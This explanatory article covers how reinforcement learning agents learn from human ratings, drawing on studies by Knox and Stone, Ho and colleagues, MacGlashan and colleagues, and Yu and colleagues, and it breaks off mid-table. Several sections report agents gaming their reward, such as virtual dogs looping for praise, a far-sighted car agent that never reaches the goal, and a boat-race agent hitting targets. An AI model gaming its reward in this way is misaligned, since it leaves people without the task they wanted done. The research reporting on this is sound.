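# Human ratings as a training signal for reinforcement learning agents, and their limits

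## What a human assessment is and how it enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and another program usually computes it. For example, a chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Researchers have also let people supply the training signal. A person watches the learner act, judges how good the behaviour was, and presses a button, moves a slider or says "good" or "bad". The learner then adjusts its behaviour based on that judgement, either alone or together with a computed reward.

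A human assessment is a person's explicit judgement of how good an agent's behaviour was. Much of the literature calls it evaluative feedback; it is also called critique, human reward or human reinforcement. The person is the rater, and a rating is one such judgement as the system records it. "Explicit" means that the rater gives the judgement consciously. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a common division between conscious feedback and information that people communicate without aiming it at the learner, such as facial expressions, which do not count as assessments here.

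### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent. For example, the agent might be a virtual dog at a fork in a path, with a house somewhere ahead. The state is the situation the dog is in (at the fork), and an action is something it can do there (go left or go right). The dog's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that it uses to choose an action in each state. Taking each path half the time is a policy, even if it isn't a good one.

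Suppose the left path reaches the house in two steps and the right path in four, and a program pays a reward of 10 at the door and nothing before. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Most systems count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, going left returns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. These are the action values at the fork. In general the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected return from the state itself, which works out as the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. For the dog that chooses at random, V is 8.145. The advantage of an action is the gap between the two:

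A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is 0.855 for going left and −0.855 for going right. Once the dog has learned always to go left, V rises to 9 and the advantage of going left falls to zero, even though the left path is the same length as before. If a rater's praise also fades as the dog improves, a system designed for steady praise will misinterpret it.

The example also shows why learning from reward alone can be slow. The dog gets nothing at the fork whichever way it turns, so it can discover only over many runs that the turn made the difference. Working out which earlier actions a reward or rating refers to is the problem of credit assignment. A person watching can say "good" right at the turn. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built their method on the assumption that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term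 effects, so the verdict can follow within a short window after the behaviour. That assumption is safe for a dog at a fork, but the rater's task is much harder when the consequences are distant or hard to see.

### What sets a rating apart from other signals

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes environment rewards from human assessments by their source. An environment reward comes from a program written in advance for one task, while an assessment comes from an observer. The program gives the same reward every time the same thing happens, but an observer can get bored, start to expect more, or leave.

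People can also teach an agent in ways other than judging it. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, first set apart demonstration, where the teacher performs the task, from everything the teacher can communicate without performing it. Within that second group, guidance concerns actions still to come and feedback concerns actions already taken. Feedback may grade the action or may go further and supply the right one. At the fork, the differences look like this:

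| Signal | What the person does | What the agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessment | Watches the dog turn right and judges the turn | Going right was poor, and perhaps how poor |
| Environment reward | Writes a program beforehand | Nothing at the fork, 10 at the door |
| Demonstration | Steers the dog to the house | Someone who knows the way goes left here |
| Advice | Names an action before the dog moves | Go left |
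| Correction | Names a better action after the dog has moved | Left would have been right |
| Comparison | Watches two walks and picks the better one | The left-hand walk beat the right-hand walk |

A rating carries less information than a correction. If an agent takes one of five paths at a fork and the rater calls the choice "bad", the agent can rule out that path but still has four left. But the rater can give this rating without knowing which of the four is right.

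Comparisons are hard to classify in this scheme. Najar and Chetouani count them as evaluative feedback, whereas *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) treats them as a separate kind of guidance. A good reason to keep them separate is that a comparison has no zero point. If a rater compares two dreadful walks, one still wins, and the result doesn't show the agent that both were dreadful.

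The systems that Najar and Chetouani survey take ratings in different forms. Some accept any number between −1 and 1, some accept only −1 or 1, some use labels of correct or wrong for actions, and some allow only praise. Systems have collected ratings through buttons, speech, gestures and even electrical recordings from the scalp.

### Why people wanted it, and the shaping problem

Many goals are hard to write down as a reward function. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. A poorly chosen reward function can teach an agent the wrong behaviour, which is worse than slowing its learning. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) describe a simulated boat race in which the highest-scoring policy was to hit special targets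 along the track, so the agent learned to do that instead of heading for the finish. Social behaviour is even harder to specify. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues wanted a chat-room agent to speak when users would welcome it, and expected that any hand-written rules for this would be inaccurate and soon out of date.

Ratings are also attractive because many people can judge a task they cannot perform. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but whose comments still help. Knox and Stone give the examples of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and controlling a robot with more moving parts than a simple controller can handle. They add that a trainer sometimes knows that the agent did well or badly but cannot say why, which makes advice much harder to give than a rating. Agents trained on ratings can even outperform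 their trainers, as happened with the Atari game Bowling in 2018 work by Warnell and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite.

Ratings also promised to save trials, which matters when each mistake is expensive. A car should not learn to drive by hitting road barriers.

Knox and Stone turned these hopes into a definite problem, which they named the shaping problem. In B. F. Skinner's work on animal learning, shaping means training an animal by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to the behaviour wanted. In Knox and Stone's version, an agent faces a task made up of successive decisions. It receives state descriptions s₁, s₂, … and picks an action at each. A human trainer observes the agent and understands a predefined measure of performance. From time to time the trainer sends positive or negative numbers h₁, h₂, … that are "correlated with the trainer's assessment of recent state-action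 pairs". The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, by that measure, from this information.

This wording already contains most of the later difficulties. The signals are occasional, so the agent needs a sensible way to handle periods without them. They correlate with the assessment, which leaves room for mistakes and for people using the scale differently. They concern recent behaviour but do not indicate which step is being assessed. The agent must also maximise a performance measure that it never sees and cannot compute.

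Knox and Stone also removed the environment reward entirely, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good and can change the goal partway through. In the wider literature, "shaping" often refers more narrowly to adding rewards to the environment's own to speed up learning.

### Once round the loop

An online study in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows the first half of the process at its simplest. Participants had to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Each time the dog moved one tile, the participant judged the move, perhaps against the ideal route or the dog's earlier behaviour; the interface did not specify which. The participant then set a slider whose labels ran from praise and treats down to scolding and a mild electric shock, and the software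 recorded a number between −50 and 50. Because participants rated every step, it was clear which action each rating referred to.

For the second half of the loop, the same paper describes a wheeled robot that, unlike the scripted dog, learned from its ratings. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, by which time the robot has made 6 to 24 more decisions. The learning algorithm therefore credited each rating to decisions from a fixed number of steps earlier, with some of the effect spreading to older ones. It then updated the policy to make the credited actions more likely if the rating was positive and less likely if it was negative. The robot acted on the new policy, the trainer saw the new behaviour, and the loop repeated.

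How a system should change the policy depends on what its designer takes the number to mean, and there are four main readings.

- **Reward to be summed.** The rating is the same kind of thing that a program would pay out, and the agent seeks the largest total over the run. If an environment reward exists too, the system can simply add the two together.
- **Value of an action.** The rater has already looked ahead, so there is nothing to add up, and the agent picks whichever action it expects to earn the best rating. TAMER, the framework of Knox and Stone, works this way.
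- **Comment on current behaviour.** The rating expresses how much better or worse the action was than what the agent usually does, which is the advantage. COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on their robot, rests on this reading.
- **Evidence about the right action.** Each "right" or "wrong" from a fallible rater shifts the probability that the action is the correct one, as in a method called Advise.

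The way a rating is interpreted affects what the agent learns. Say a rater who used to give +1 for turning left now gives +0.2, because the agent has been getting it right all afternoon. As reward, the new rating is a smaller reward for the same action. As a value, it means turning left is now a worse action, and after enough such ratings the agent may switch to another path for which it expects 0.5. As a comment on current behaviour, it mildly encourages the agent to continue. As evidence, in a system that records only right and wrong, it counts exactly as much as the original +1.

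### From chat rooms to language models

Najar and Chetouani trace one strand of this work to 1994, when Dorigo and Colombetti set the discount factor to zero so that each signal applied only to the action just taken. The best-documented early trial with a crowd of ordinary users involved Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count it among the first systems to put a person in the loop. Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent, and anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it.

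Between May and October 2000, Isbell and colleagues logged 63,123 of these actions and 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one rating for every twenty actions. When users showed clear preferences, Cobot learned to match them. But its average reward fell over the five months. The researchers attributed this partly to users growing bored and partly to satisfied users no longer giving ratings.

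Other groups trained entertainment robots and animated characters. Kaplan and colleagues taught a robotic dog and Blumberg and colleagues taught a simulated one, both using a version of clicker training, in which the trainer can only praise. Thomaz and Breazeal let people reward an agent in a virtual kitchen and added these ratings to the environment's reward. Knox and Stone, who review these systems, point out that neither dog project measured performance against an explicit standard. In 2009, they had the agent learn a model that predicts the trainer's ratings, so that it could keep acting on predicted ratings after the trainer had left. In two test tasks, agents taught by people without special training reached a good policy in fewer attempts than agents learning alone.

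Deep neural networks then removed the need for hand-picked descriptions of the state. The Bowling agents of 2018 learned from screen pixels, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from pixels in Minecraft.

Meanwhile, other researchers were using preferences instead of scores. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed in 2011 that the goal could be inferred from people's preferences between behaviours. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined this idea with deep networks. They showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and trained a reward model, a function that predicts human judgements, to supply the reward. According to Zhang and colleagues, this could work with human feedback amounting to as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

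This line of work led to the training of large language models, where the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came into use. Pairwise comparison became so common there, Metz and colleagues observe, that many people use the name only for learning from preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues define it more broadly, to include numerical scores and plain good-or-bad verdicts.

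## What people mean when they reward or punish an agent

A system can treat the same rating as a reward, a value, a comment or evidence, and the best choice depends partly on what the rater meant. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested two hypotheses about what people mean by their feedback. Under "feedback as reinforcement", rewards are incentives, and the teacher arranges them so that the learner earns the most reward by behaving as the teacher wants. Under "feedback as communication", a reward is a message that the action was correct, and the teacher expects the learner to infer the intended behaviour from these messages.

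One example is a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. If the candy is an incentive, he should conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. If it is a message, he should conclude from it that using the toilet is correct. He uses the toilet again in both cases, so an onlooker would struggle to tell which kind of teaching his parents had used.

### Two kinds of learner

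Ho and colleagues tested the two hypotheses without asking people to explain how they teach. They defined a learner for each hypothesis and checked which one could learn from people's ratings. Both learners receive a rating f between −1 and 1 after each action.

The reward-maximising learner treats ratings the way an ordinary reinforcement learning agent treats a programmed reward. In each state it picks the action with the highest action value, calculated as if it will also choose the highest-valued action in every later state.

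The action-signalling learner does not add ratings up. It considers every policy that the teacher might have in mind and updates the probability of each one by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | ratings) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

Here π* is the policy the teacher wants, f₀ is the rating for taking action a₀ in state s₀, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In the learner's model of the teacher, praise is more probable when an action matches π* and punishment is more probable when it doesn't. In the version Ho and colleagues ran, a rating f multiplies the odds that the action matches π* by e^(2f). A rating of +1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, 0 leaves them unchanged, and −0.5 cuts them to about 37% of their previous level.

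If the task is a single choice, such as pressing a lever, the two learners behave the same way. They can behave differently when the task has several steps and the learner can return to an earlier state.

### How ordinary praise creates a loop

Suppose a dog stands one step from the door of a house it should enter. Going in earns +1 and ends the run. Stepping back earns a scolding worth −0.5, and stepping forward again earns +1. Most people would see nothing odd in this, because it rewards the right moves and punishes the wrong one.

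A reward-maximising dog can go in now, which is worth 1, or it can step back and forward again. One lap is worth −0.5 + γ, because the +1 arrives a step later. Each further lap comes two steps after the last, so its worth shrinks by a factor of γ². Looping forever is therefore worth

(γ − 0.5)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

This exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.82. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 2.1, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth 24.6, so the teacher would need to give a reward of more than 24.6 at the door to get the dog inside. Limiting the length of a run does not solve the problem. A single lap followed by going in is worth −0.5 + γ + γ², which passes 1 at the same value of γ, so above that value the dog would still delay going in.

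The threshold depends heavily on how the teacher responds to the step back. The table uses the five marked responses from the slider in the experiments described below and keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Response to stepping back | Rating | Looping beats going in when γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Mild shock | −1 | Never |
| Scolding | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.62 |
| Praise | +0.5 | 0.37 |
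| Treats | +1 | 0 |

Ho and colleagues call this kind of loop a positive reward cycle, a problem that Ng, Harada and Russell had analysed for programmed rewards in 1999. Loosely, the term covers any loop that earns net positive ratings. Ho and colleagues also define it more strictly, as a case where the looping route earns more discounted reward than the behaviour being taught. At γ = 0.7 the loop above earns a total of about 0.39, but it is harmless because going in earns 1.

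The action-signalling dog doesn't have this difficulty with these ratings. It takes the +1 as evidence for going in and the −0.5 as evidence against stepping back, so another lap would only give it more of the same evidence.

This gives a way to test the two hypotheses. If people think of rewards as incentives, they should avoid creating loops, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them. They could do this by giving smaller rewards for the steps along the way or by punishing the step back more. People who think of rewards as messages have no reason to do either.

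### Dogs on a garden path

Ho and colleagues designed a task with nine tiles in a three-by-three square. The dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden, which the dog must stay out of.

In Experiment 1a, 39 online participants rated 24 single moves, covering every possible move from every tile. Each move showed a differently coloured dog, to make clear that these were separate learners. The slider ran from a shock to treats, and the instructions described equal distances from the middle as equally good or bad.

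Thirty-six of the 39 participants produced at least one positive reward cycle. To decide whether a loop through the garden was positive, the researchers asked each participant whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing, rather than assuming that one praise cancels one scolding. For example, 35 participants thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. In a separate numerical analysis at γ = 0.99, the ratings of 38 participants would have led a reward-maximising dog into a loop.

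The researchers had also chosen in advance a six-step loop that went along the path, down through the garden and back to the start. Participants' ratings for this loop added up to +1.20 on average. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier, 2015 report of this experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues found only one participant whose ratings looked designed for a reward maximiser.

The labels mixed physical reinforcers, such as a shock or a biscuit, with speech, such as "Good dog!", which might have affected the results. In Experiment 1b, 40 people therefore used a purely physical scale, from shock and tap to rub and biscuit, and another 40 used a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Thirty-six of the first group and 35 of the second produced positive cycles, so people used physical and verbal feedback in the same way.

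Rating isolated moves differs from training one animal over time, when a sensible trainer might reward every step at first and stop later. In Experiment 2a, 37 participants trained a single dog over eight "game days". The researchers had scripted the dog's progress, so it improved whatever the participants did, and it behaved perfectly on days six and seven. On the eighth day it walked the six-step loop, and the ratings for that loop still came to +0.67 on average.

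Experiment 2b gave another 41 people a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the average total was +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rewards for the correct steps along the way had fallen but were still clearly positive. This result is the weakest part of the case that people use rewards to communicate, since they did reduce them to some extent as the dog succeeded. But someone designing incentives would have had little reason to wait so long to reduce them, and other loops in the same ratings may still have had positive totals.

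### When the learner exploits the ratings

A scripted dog cannot take advantage of a loop, so in Experiment 3 the participants taught real learning algorithms, with 180 people in each of three versions. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward, two by planning ahead with a map of the garden and two by learning through trial and error. The other two were action-signalling learners. Each participant taught one learner for ten game days of up to ten steps each.

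The researchers first confirmed with simulated teachers that all six algorithms could learn the task from a teacher who mainly rewarded reaching the house and punished backward steps. Human teachers got every type of learner to stay on the path, but in general only the action-signalling learners went on to finish the task reliably. The reward maximisers tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise.

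The participants also had more trouble teaching the better reward maximisers. Learners that planned ahead finished the task less often than learners that used trial and error, and the planners that did finish had often failed to discover the loop that earned more reward. If people were designing incentives, a learner that responds better to incentives should have been easier to teach.

The participants also did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps when a learner exploited them. In the first version, they gave the planning algorithms slightly larger rewards for those steps. The pattern held in a second version, where the learner did not explore randomly, and in a third, where the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

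In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) had already suggested why people might teach this way. They imagine a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The mentor eventually stops reading the student's work, but the student keeps writing clearly. A pure reward maximiser would drop the habit when the praise stopped, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food. But if the student learned something about good writing from the praise, he has reason to continue.

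The communication account allows a reward's meaning to depend on how pleasant it is. Ho and colleagues point out that a biscuit probably works as a sign of correctness because dogs like biscuits, and that few people would use a shock to mean "well done". They also expect people to combine communication and incentives in many settings. Their experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people use ratings purely as incentives, but the details of the communication account are much less certain.

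### Generous raters and far-sighted agents

Computer scientists had run into the same loops when training agents. In 2012 Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named them "positive circuits" and traced them to raters' habit of giving more positive reward than negative. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave mostly positive reward. Thomaz and Breazeal had seen the same tendency in their virtual kitchen. By Knox and Stone's account, 16 of the 18 participants in that study gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst, and 69.8% of all rewards were positive.

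Generous ratings make loops more likely, but loops can form without them. In Ho and colleagues' Experiment 1a, the ratings averaged −0.03, almost exactly neutral, yet nearly every participant created a loop. This happens because a reward maximiser finds and repeats the moves that earn it the most reward, whatever the average rating across all possible moves.

Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects had avoided much of the trouble, apparently without identifying it. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. Researchers working with human rewards had often chosen lower values, such as 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Thomaz and Breazeal's agent, and 0 for Knox and Stone's own TAMER.

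To test the effect of the discount factor γ, Knox and Stone took reward models learned from 19 people who had trained the simulated car. They held each model fixed and let an agent maximise its predicted rewards at different values of γ. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top of the hill in the allotted 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet under every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was succeeding at its given objective without learning what the trainers wanted to teach.

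Those 19 people had trained agents that used γ = 0, and they might have rated a far-sighted agent differently. In a live experiment that addressed this, 42 online participants trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, with γ set at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Thirty-five of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from people who had given mostly negative reward.

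The trainers did react to the agents they had. In the groups with γ at 0.99 or 1, most people gave more punishment than reward. One person in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Ho and colleagues found that teachers did not adapt, but both findings can be true because the two teams measured different things. Knox and Stone compared total reward with total punishment, and an agent that wanders more will naturally receive more punishment. Ho and colleagues looked at the reward people gave for correct steps, which a teacher can keep the same while punishing a wandering agent more.

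### When heavy discounting works, and what it costs

With the discount factor γ at 0, the dog ignores rewards from future laps. Beside the door, it goes in because going in earns +1 and stepping back earns −0.5. Heavy discounting works whenever the rater gives the right action a higher rating than every other action available in the same state.

If the rater gives treats for both directions along the path, as in the last row of the table, changing γ does not help. At γ = 0 the dog has no reason to prefer going in, and at any higher value it prefers to loop. Ho and colleagues found that some people rate in roughly this way.

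Even when heavy discounting works, it leaves more for the trainer to do. An agent that looks only one step ahead can learn which actions its trainer likes but not what they are for, so the trainer has to supervise every part of the task. A far-sighted agent could in principle learn that the water is the goal and find its own way there.

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tried to keep this advantage without the loops by changing what happened at the goal. Their first maze task was episodic, meaning that each run ended at the goal and the robot received no more reward. In the continuing version, reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, where it could go on to receive more reward.

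The dog example shows why this helps. Suppose that going in returns the dog to the start of the path, where each correct step earns +1. Doing the task repeatedly is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 10, compared with 2.1 for the loop by the door, so the dog no longer loses anything by finishing.

In an experiment by Knox and Stone with 107 trainers, success was about equally high for every discount factor (γ) below 1. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they then examined what the successful robots had learned. They started each robot from ten different cells off its usual route. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten, and robots trained at lower values generally did worse. When the usual route was blocked just before the goal, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at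 lower values. Robots with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could explain some of the gap in the test with ten starting cells.

The remedy also required the robot to plan across the whole maze. The maze was small enough that the robot could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times between steps. In a large task, an agent usually has to concentrate on situations close to its current one. When Knox and Stone limited the planning in this way, the robot took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, up from 70. They suspect that generous ratings made familiar places look better than unexplored ones, so the robot stayed near where it had already been.

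Removing all positive ratings would break the loops, but an agent that receives only punishment does best by ending the run as soon as possible. That is useful if the only way to end it is to reach the goal. If falling into a pit close to the start also ends the run, the agent can limit its punishment by jumping in. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications at the time, and far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a direction for research.

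### The same step, judged differently

Both of Ho and colleagues' learners rest on the assumption that a given action means the same thing to the rater whenever it occurs. For the action-signalling learner, a correct action should earn praise whether the dog does it for the first or the fiftieth time. The falling rewards in Experiment 2 suggest that this assumption is too simple, and MacGlashan and colleagues tested it more directly with the virtual dog and slider described earlier.

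The researchers told each participant that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two runs the dog behaved accordingly. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared how the three groups rated the first step of that run, which was the same for every dog.

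| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rated a virtual dog's actions on a scale from −50 to 50. Those whose dog had previously done worse mildly approved of the same step that everyone else disapproved of. Such ratings are called policy-dependent because they depend on how the agent has been behaving as well as on the action. They would look like contradictory data to a system that treats each rating as a fixed fact about the action. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to learn from policy-dependent ratings.

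The ratings do not fit a pure comparison with past behaviour, however. A dog that had always taken the detour was behaving as usual, so a rater making that comparison should have given it about 0, but participants gave it −18.3. They may also have been judging the dog against the ideal route, or losing patience with a dog that had not improved after two rounds of feedback. The good dogs, whose behaviour had got worse, received a slightly less negative average rating, though the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Improvement from bad behaviour clearly changed the sign of the rating, but the data are much weaker evidence about how raters combine progress with an absolute standard.

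Raters also use rewards to guide what the agent does next. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people did this as well as judging past actions. In their virtual kitchen, people could attach a reward to a particular object, and some used this to point out what the agent should pick up next. A learner that credits every reward to recent behaviour will misinterpret this guidance. If the agent has just made a mistake and the person rewards the bowl it should reach for now, the learner will reinforce the mistake.

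### Teachers who rate places

Ho and colleagues found a pattern in the ratings from Experiment 1a that neither hypothesis had predicted. When they grouped participants by similarity, 15 fell into a cluster that rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 approved of moves onto the path and disapproved of moves into the garden, largely regardless of direction. They might still praise a dog for walking away from the house as long as it stayed on the path. The remaining eight formed several smaller groups.

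Confusion about the task does not explain this well, since 11 of the 16 participants had mentioned getting to the house when asked beforehand what they were teaching. The participants may have meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later, or they may have assumed that a dog already knows the difference between paths and gardens. Ho and colleagues raise both possibilities but cannot distinguish between them with their data.

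A designer cannot easily fix this by programming the learner to expect such teachers. One of the two action-signalling learners in Experiment 3 initially assumed that the teacher gave each tile a good, bad or neutral value. In the first version, it finished the task less often than the learner that treated every policy as equally likely. It too readily inferred that the path tiles were good in themselves, and people had to teach it that only the house was the goal.

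The nine tiles and the 30-cell maze are also very small, and the rater can see everything and knows the right move at every step. The people in the dog and maze experiments were online workers who taught for one short session, and most were training a cartoon dog or robot. Ho and colleagues' teachers had at most a hundred steps to notice that a learner was exploiting them, and nobody told them how it learned. The learners had no wishes of their own, whereas a real dog gets tired of walking in circles or wants to do something else. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create such loops at home and whether their children exploit them.

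## How consistent ratings are, and what the scale changes

The people who trained the virtual dogs had a slider, but many systems give the rater only two buttons. Two buttons are quick to use and make clear which ratings are praise, but they record less detail. A choice between two buttons carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10 can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. On the longer scale, a rater can give 6 to a move that was right but clumsy and 10 to a perfect one, instead of marking both "good".

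The extra detail in a rating scale only helps if raters use the numbers consistently. A rater might give the same move a 6 now and an 8 later. The steps may also be unequal, so that going from 5 to 7 takes a bigger improvement than going from 3 to 5. A scale without negative numbers has no agreed point where bad becomes good. Metz and colleagues suggest that fewer options might make ratings more consistent, because the options would be more distinct.

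### The same hundred clips, twice

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off with 90 online workers. Half rated with "good" and "bad" buttons and half with numbers from 0 to 10. Everyone watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button, with one action per clip. The researchers did not tell participants that the second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

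The researchers then counted how often people agreed with their own earlier ratings. The last column of the table gives the agreement expected from someone who clicked at random, with every option equally likely.

| Scale | What counts as agreement | Observed | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same button | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
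| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

On a second viewing, people changed nearly a quarter of their good-or-bad verdicts, even though the task was very easy. If all of these changes were independent mistakes, equally likely on either viewing, each verdict had about a 14% chance of being wrong. People using the eleven-point scale rarely repeated the exact number, but their second rating was usually close to the first. When ratings within 2 points of each other counted as a match, the two groups were equally consistent. This test is less lenient than it sounds, because random clicking would produce a match less often than it would with two buttons. But if people could easily have given an 8 instead of a 6, the scale has far fewer than eleven usable steps.

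Between the two sessions, 74 of the 90 participants also changed their average rating by more than 0.5 points on the long scale, or 0.05 on the two-button scale; 48 became more generous and 26 harsher. Random mistakes would push some people past such a low threshold, but under a stricter statistical test, 15 of the 45 people using buttons and 27 of the 45 using numbers still showed a change.

Raters differed from one another even more. On average, the ratings of a person using two buttons differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the others in the group, compared with 84.4% for a person using the long scale. Part of this gap may arise because a finer scale makes differences easier to detect.

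Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two scales in how well the ratings tracked three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from them: action values, the ranking of the available actions, and advantages. There is therefore no sign that the longer scale's extra noise did harm, or that its extra detail helped before any processing. The longer scale took raters almost no extra time, with both groups averaging just under 30 minutes.

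### Turning scores into weighted verdicts

Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY to make use of the extra detail. It converts each score into a weighted positive or negative label, using only that rater's own scores.

1. Collect the first 20 scores and split them at their average into a high group and a low group.
2. Try each new score in both groups. Keep it in the group that leaves the two further apart, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores in one group would have to move to match the other. A score in the high group counts as positive and a score in the low group as negative.
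3. Give the score a weight. Let A be the share of its own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and B the share that lies between its group's average and the score itself. The weight is 1 + A + B if the score is on the far side of its group's average from the other group, and 1 − A + B if it is on the near side.
4. If the score falls within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, move the lowest score in the high group to the low group and the highest score in the low group to the high group. This reduces the overlap. A score that has only just arrived stays where it is.

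For example, suppose the high group averages 8, the low group averages 3, and half of the high group lies between those averages. If 40% of the high group lies between 8 and 10, a score of 10 becomes +1.9. If 25% lies between 7 and 8, a score of 7 becomes +0.75. But if 40% lies between 6 and 8, a score of 6 becomes +0.9, so the formula oddly counts a 6 for more than a 7.

Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's ratings and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. They measured performance by the environment reward, which could range from −50 to 14 per run. Agents trained on filtered scores earned 4.22 more on average than agents trained on good-or-bad ratings, and 5.12 more than agents trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted. The filtered-score agents also outperformed agents trained with two simpler methods, earning 4.99 more than those whose scores were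 split at a fixed cutoff of 5 and 6.07 more than those whose scores were split at the average of recent scores.

Agents trained on raw scores from the longer scale did slightly worse than those trained with buttons. The longer scale helped once the filter accounted for how each person used the numbers. The experiment does not separate the effect of the grouping from that of the weights. It also covers only one simple task, in which raters saw each clip twice within half an hour and watched recordings of a robot that never responded to them, so it cannot show how ratings change over days or with a robot that is visibly learning.

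Finer answers carried more information in Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, where people compared pairs of robot paths. They gave some answers with a slider that showed how strongly they preferred one path, and others by choosing one path, the other, or "about equal". In experiments with 18 and 14 people, the slider answers better predicted the same people's answers about new pairs. But the answers about new pairs also came from sliders, which may have favoured that method. Participants found the slider slightly harder to use and were not significantly happier with the paths the robot learned from it.

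Another way to deal with unequal steps is to use only the order of the ratings. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let eight people choose how many classes to use when rating simulated robots. The raters used from 4 to 12 classes, and some put just one clip in a class. The learning method is trained to predict a higher return for a clip in a higher class, whatever the distance between the classes. It outperformed an earlier method that needs a numerical range for each class. The order can still be wrong if a rater's standards rise during the session, since an early "good" may then describe worse behaviour than a later "okay".

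### Why averaging cures only random error

Whether collecting more ratings and averaging them corrects for inconsistency depends on why the ratings differ. Suppose a clip deserves a 6 by the designer's standard.

| Why the scores differ | Four scores for the clip | Average | Effect of more ratings of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
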